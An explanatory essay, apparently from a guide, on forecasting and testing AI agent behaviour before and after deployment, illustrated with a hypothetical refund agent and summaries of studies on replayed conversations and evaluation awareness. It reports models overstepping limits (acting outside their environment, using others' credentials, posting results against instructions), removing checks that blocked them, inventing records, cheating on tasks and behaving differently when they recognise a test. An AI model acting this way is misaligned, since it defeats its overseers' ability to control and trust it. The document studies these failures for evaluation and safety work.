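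A forecast needs an expected rate, a population of sessions and a period. The refund company could predict that the agent will correctly handle between 78% and 90% of all refund requests that customers send by chat in the first 14 days. It should also decide in advance who will judge the sessions and by what rule. The judges should get a random sample of sessions, not just the ones that drew complaints, because customers rarely complain about a refund that was too large.

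Suppose employees check 400 random requests and find that the agent handled 292 correctly, or 73%. The 95% interval runs from about 68% to 77%, which is entirely below the forecast range, so the forecast failed.

The company then needs to know why the agent fell short of the forecast. The 84% estimate behind the forecast assumed that half the customers would dispute the policy. If 70% actually did, the same test results predict about 78% (0.3 × 97.5% + 0.7 × 70%), so the different mix of customers explains about half of the 11-point shortfall. The agent must also have done worse than in the test on the same kinds of request, possibly because of a condition that the test left out.

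Two things can make a company's forecasts look more accurate than they are. If a forecast is alarming enough to stop a launch, nobody can compare it with deployment results, so the track record contains mostly reassuring forecasts. Safeguards can also hide failures. If employees block wrong refunds, the company should count the wrong refunds the agent tried to pay as well as those that went through.

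### Forecasts from replayed conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues made forecasts of this kind for OpenAI's GPT-5 models. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information, cut each one off after a user message and had the new model write the next reply. Language-model graders checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The forecast for each kind was the share of replies that showed it. For GPT-5.4, the researchers froze the graders and the forecasts, then ran the graders on real conversations with the released model.

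The replays correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 comparable cases in which a real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's existing test, made of prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 of 13 right. The rates predicted from the replays were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

However, a forecast that every rate would stay the same as with the previous model did almost as well. For GPT-5.4, the replays were more accurate than this "no-change" forecast in only 11 of the 20 categories, and the preregistered overall comparison showed no advantage for the replays. They did better where rates changed a lot, and were more accurate in 8 of 11 categories. A company that forecasts the effect of a new version should also check whether a no-change forecast would have been more accurate.

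The worst forecast, for how often a model would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched the web, was too low by a factor of 21. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the replay software and the live system, not from changes in what users asked for. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

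The study has some limits as a model for other companies. The researchers froze the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the production results, but they had updated their method after the model's release, so the forecasts weren't strictly pre-release. The same graders were used for both the forecasts and the production results, so if they missed a kind of misbehavior in both, the forecast would still seem accurate. Each replay also covered only one reply, so it couldn't show what happens after 200 tool calls.

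Agent sessions are harder to replay because each tool call needs a result. For about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tools. It could consult the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and read-only versions of online services. A third model then tried to pick the real session from a pair containing one real and one simulated session. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra information and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it, which is about what guessing would give.

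A simulated response can look realistic but contain the wrong account balance. The refund company can avoid this for its own orders by restoring the database to its state before each session, though it would still have to simulate the courier and the payment provider.

Outsiders don't have access to a developer's logs, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI data. That may be accurate enough to identify which problems are common, at least in chat, but nobody has shown that it works for agents.

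### When an agent recognizes the test

A replayed conversation also has the advantage of not looking much like a test. If a model recognizes that it is being evaluated (evaluation awareness) and behaves differently because of it, the result may not hold in deployment, even if the test reproduces every other condition.

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own runs as tests or real use. It labeled at least 98.9% of runs from each group of ordinary benchmarks as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question. But a model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about it while working, or act differently if it does.

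Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, gave six models long tasks in which they met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle, and compared their responses with those at similar moments in real use. All six did worse in the test. They heeded warnings 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points less often than in real Codex sessions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

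This is surprising if one expects models to behave better when watched. In their reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real sessions. However, they often guessed wrong about what the test was for. Infobae reports that the success rate was 61.3% when the model correctly guessed that it should respect warnings, and 22.8% when it thought the test was about resisting hostile instructions hidden in its data. A model that believes the latter has a reason to ignore a warning, because the warning could be the attack.

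Those two percentages alone don't show that the guess caused the behavior, so Hsu and Arnesen varied what they told the models about the test. Telling them only that they were in a test made no significant difference to the success rate, but naming the right purpose and naming the wrong one moved it substantially in opposite directions. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a related pattern in an open model, Qwen3-32B, which complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the user was testing its abilities than when it thought the user was testing its limits.

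Other models do behave better when they are told about a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts agents to cheat, identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's barely changed (57% to 53%). peralice calls the result, from a quick experiment on one task, very tentative. But an older study by OpenAI and Apollo Research found a similar effect, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. A model lied or withheld information more often when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from its reasoning, and less often when they added such thoughts.

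Evaluation awareness can make a score too high or too low, and the error can change with the next version of the model, so a tester can't correct for it by assuming that every score is too good. The refund company could give its agent the unapproved $340 refund request in four versions: with no mention of a test, with a statement that this is a test, with a statement that the test measures obedience to company rules, and with a statement that it measures speed of service. If the last two give very different results, the score depends on what the agent infers the company wants.

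*A Framework for Eval Awareness* points out that even a model that believes a test is real may act differently in deployment if the test depicts the wrong setting. Hsu and Arnesen could match their test cases to real sessions only approximately, so this may explain part of the gap they found between the two.

### Ranks that transfer and rates that don't

OpenAI also says that the models with better scores on the warnings test tended to do better in real use. If so, the test is still useful for choosing between models, although it gives the wrong rate for each of them. Six models are not many, though. Two unrelated rankings of six models would have a rank correlation of at least 0.6 about one time in eight. (A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.)

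In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel and colleagues propose basing agent rankings on such transfer. They call it predictive validity and define it as the correlation between agents' ranks on the test and their ranks on tasks outside it.

Their main evidence comes from a competition with 149 teams, in which agents received public scores and later scores on hidden tasks. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.69 for planning, based on 20 teams, and −0.13 for execution, based on 13. The 95% interval for execution runs from −0.64 to 0.45, so the researchers treat that result as only suggestive. In planning, the ranks transferred fairly well, although scores fell by an average of 11.3 points. In OpenAI's warnings test, by contrast, the models' rates were better in real use than in the test.

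The proposal has three criteria, each with a larger change from the original test:

| Criterion | What changes | Equivalent for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks | a random part of the benchmark is kept back | new refund requests of the same kind |
| Transfer between subsets | the ranking comes from some task types, the check from another | rank on refunds, check on address changes |
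| Altered wording | same request, but with paraphrases, new names, shifted dates or irrelevant details | Mei asks for the same refund in a rambling email |

Patel and colleagues also suggest a score that combines these results for each agent. With *Ȳ* as its average score on the test, σ as the spread of its rank across the criteria and IQR as the spread of its scores across tasks, the formula is

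PV = α*Ȳ* − βσ − γ·IQR

The weights α, β and γ and the formula itself are still undecided. If β were too large, the formula would favor an agent that consistently ranks last over a good agent whose rank varies slightly.

The paper contains no new experiments. It cites an industrial maintenance benchmark on which the pass rate was 84.1% for bearings but 42.7% for motors, and fell from 80.6% to 48.6% when requests were phrased as vaguely as an operator might phrase them. These large drops don't show whether the ranking of agents would change. All three criteria also compare one set of benchmark tasks with another. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data linking their rankings to outcomes in real use, such as how often operators override the agent. They therefore haven't tested predictive validity in the stricter sense of forecasting a later outcome in deployment. Williams and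 colleagues did make that comparison.

### What logs show that scores hide

A score alone doesn't show why a forecast failed. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases where reading the logs changed how a result was interpreted. Several come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), which covers 21,730 agent runs. In some of those runs, web-browsing agents found the benchmark's own dataset online instead of researching the answer. In others, customer-service agents refunded or charged customers more than twice the correct amount. In a pass rate, these errors count the same as a typing error.

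Logs can also show that an agent is better than its score. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that refuses a task usually scores zero, just like a model that can't do it, even though the company may want the model to refuse in deployment.

The amount of evidence a tester needs from the logs depends on the question. Kirgis and colleagues note that a few confirmed cases may be enough to show that an agent sometimes deletes databases, so the search should above all avoid missing any. If the tester wants to estimate a rate, false alarms matter just as much as missed cases. For example, if 1% of refunds are wrong, a search that finds 90% of the wrong ones and also flags 2% of the correct ones will flag nearly 3% of all refunds. The company should therefore have a person check a sample of both flagged and unflagged sessions.

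Skimming logs isn't always reliable either. While testing Fable 5.2, peralice saw a grader flag runs as cheating and at first thought the grader had a bug, because the model's descriptions of its work sounded so honest. But the numbers in the model's code differed from the ones it had described.

### OpenAI's long-running model

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes failures that OpenAI's tests had missed. It concerns the same model that posted its benchmark results publicly against instructions. The model could work on one problem for a very long time and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI gave a limited number of employees access to the model and monitored its behavior.

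Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when a restriction blocked them. This model often kept trying, and sometimes acted outside the limits of its environment. In other cases, each step looked acceptable, but the combined result was one that nobody would have approved. The existing tests, made for models that worked for shorter periods, hadn't captured this behavior.

OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs, gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing, and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the sessions that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention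 in the several weeks that followed.

According to OpenAI, improvement on the tests built from incidents led to safer behavior in use. If so, these tests measure something that matters in deployment. But this is the company's own account, and it provided no failure rates, number of sessions or comparison group. OpenAI also introduced the training, the monitor and the new tests together, so an outsider can't tell how much each contributed.

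The refund company could get clearer evidence from the same method. After a wrong refund, it can remove the customer's personal details, restore the database to its state just before the mistake and rerun the session. It should run the old agent several times before testing the new one. OpenAI notes that its replays didn't always reproduce the original misbehavior, partly because models behave differently from run to run. If the old refund agent repeats the mistake in only four of ten replays, a new agent that also makes it in four of ten has not improved, even though its other six runs look like fixes.

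The company should also vary the details so that a new agent can't pass by recognizing one customer's order. It should keep some incidents out of training and development, then check whether the agent improves on those too.

### Fixed tests, observation and auditing

By December 3, 2026, when OpenAI published a broader account of how it measures alignment (whether its models behave as intended), it was combining several kinds of evidence:

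| Method | What it's good for | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of tests for known problems | comparing models and finding regressions | covers only known problems; models may recognize it |
| Observation during training and use | finding failures in real work that nobody thought to test | users and tasks change; monitors miss things; rare failures take a long time to appear |
| Agents that search for misbehavior | finding rare or dangerous failures before they happen in use | the results depend on the searchers' methods and don't give a real-world rate |

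РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* describes the limits of the last method, in which one agent changes the task and its environment, watches how the tested model reacts and adapts its next attempt. OpenAI says this has revealed models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. If the refund company ran such a search and found ten ways to get a wrong refund, it would know ten things to repair, but not what share of customers would trigger any of them.

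When a safeguard blocks a bad action during observation, the company can't learn what the agent would have done next. OpenAI also warns that its internal use reflects how its own researchers work. Similarly, a company that first tries its refund agent on employees would learn little about how the agent handles angry customers.

Findings from one method can be used in the others. OpenAI turns some of what its searching agents find into fixed tests. After a problem is repaired, a fixed test can measure whether the repair worked, and observation can show whether the problem still occurs in use.

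### Better tests or a limited release

People disagree about how much of this work should happen before release. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior, so developers should combine tests with a limited release, close monitoring and the ability to stop. The best evidence for this view is its long-running model, whose failures appeared during long stretches of real work and were found while few people had access. More testing of the old kind might have delayed the model for months without revealing them. A limited release also avoids the problem of models recognizing tests and includes users who react to what the agent does.

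The opposing argument is that checking results in deployment can harm other people. When the long-running model posted its results in public, other participants in the benchmark used its method in their own submissions before OpenAI could withdraw the post. This did little harm, but those participants hadn't agreed to be in a trial, and OpenAI couldn't undo the effect. As with live tests of tool servers, the developer gets the information while someone else may be harmed, and stopping after a medical record has leaked doesn't help the patient.

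The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praises OpenAI for pausing and publishing its account, but doesn't accept monitoring as a lasting solution. On this view, a limited release is useful if it reveals why a model ignores restrictions. If the developer only patches each incident, the model still tends to ignore restrictions, and a more capable version may get past the monitor.

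Better tests could also catch more than OpenAI's July account suggests. Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of their replayed conversations would have revealed the calculator habit before GPT-5.1's release. This result is encouraging but not strong evidence, because it concerns one fairly common behavior that they already knew about. Replays can't contain a failure that depends on something new in the product, and a failure that happens once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a million.

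The number of failures that occur before the company stops the agent depends on how many the monitor catches. If the monitor catches a share *d* of failures, each independently of the others, and the company stops the agent at the first one caught, the average number of failures, including that one, is 1/*d*. For wrong refunds, the average is two if the monitor catches half of them and ten if it catches one in ten. The average is the same for rare failures, which only take longer to reach it. Releasing the agent to fewer customers doesn't lower the average either, but it gives the company more time to respond.

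The refund company can afford a few wrong refunds of $54, provided it pays for them itself and corrects any mistake that left a customer short. For such failures, a limited release after basic tests is reasonable. The same reasoning doesn't apply to sending a customer's address to a stranger, because even a perfect monitor would catch the first case only after it had happened. The company should test for that failure in a sandbox, and keep the agent from seeing other customers' addresses until it has a safeguard that blocks such messages before they are sent.
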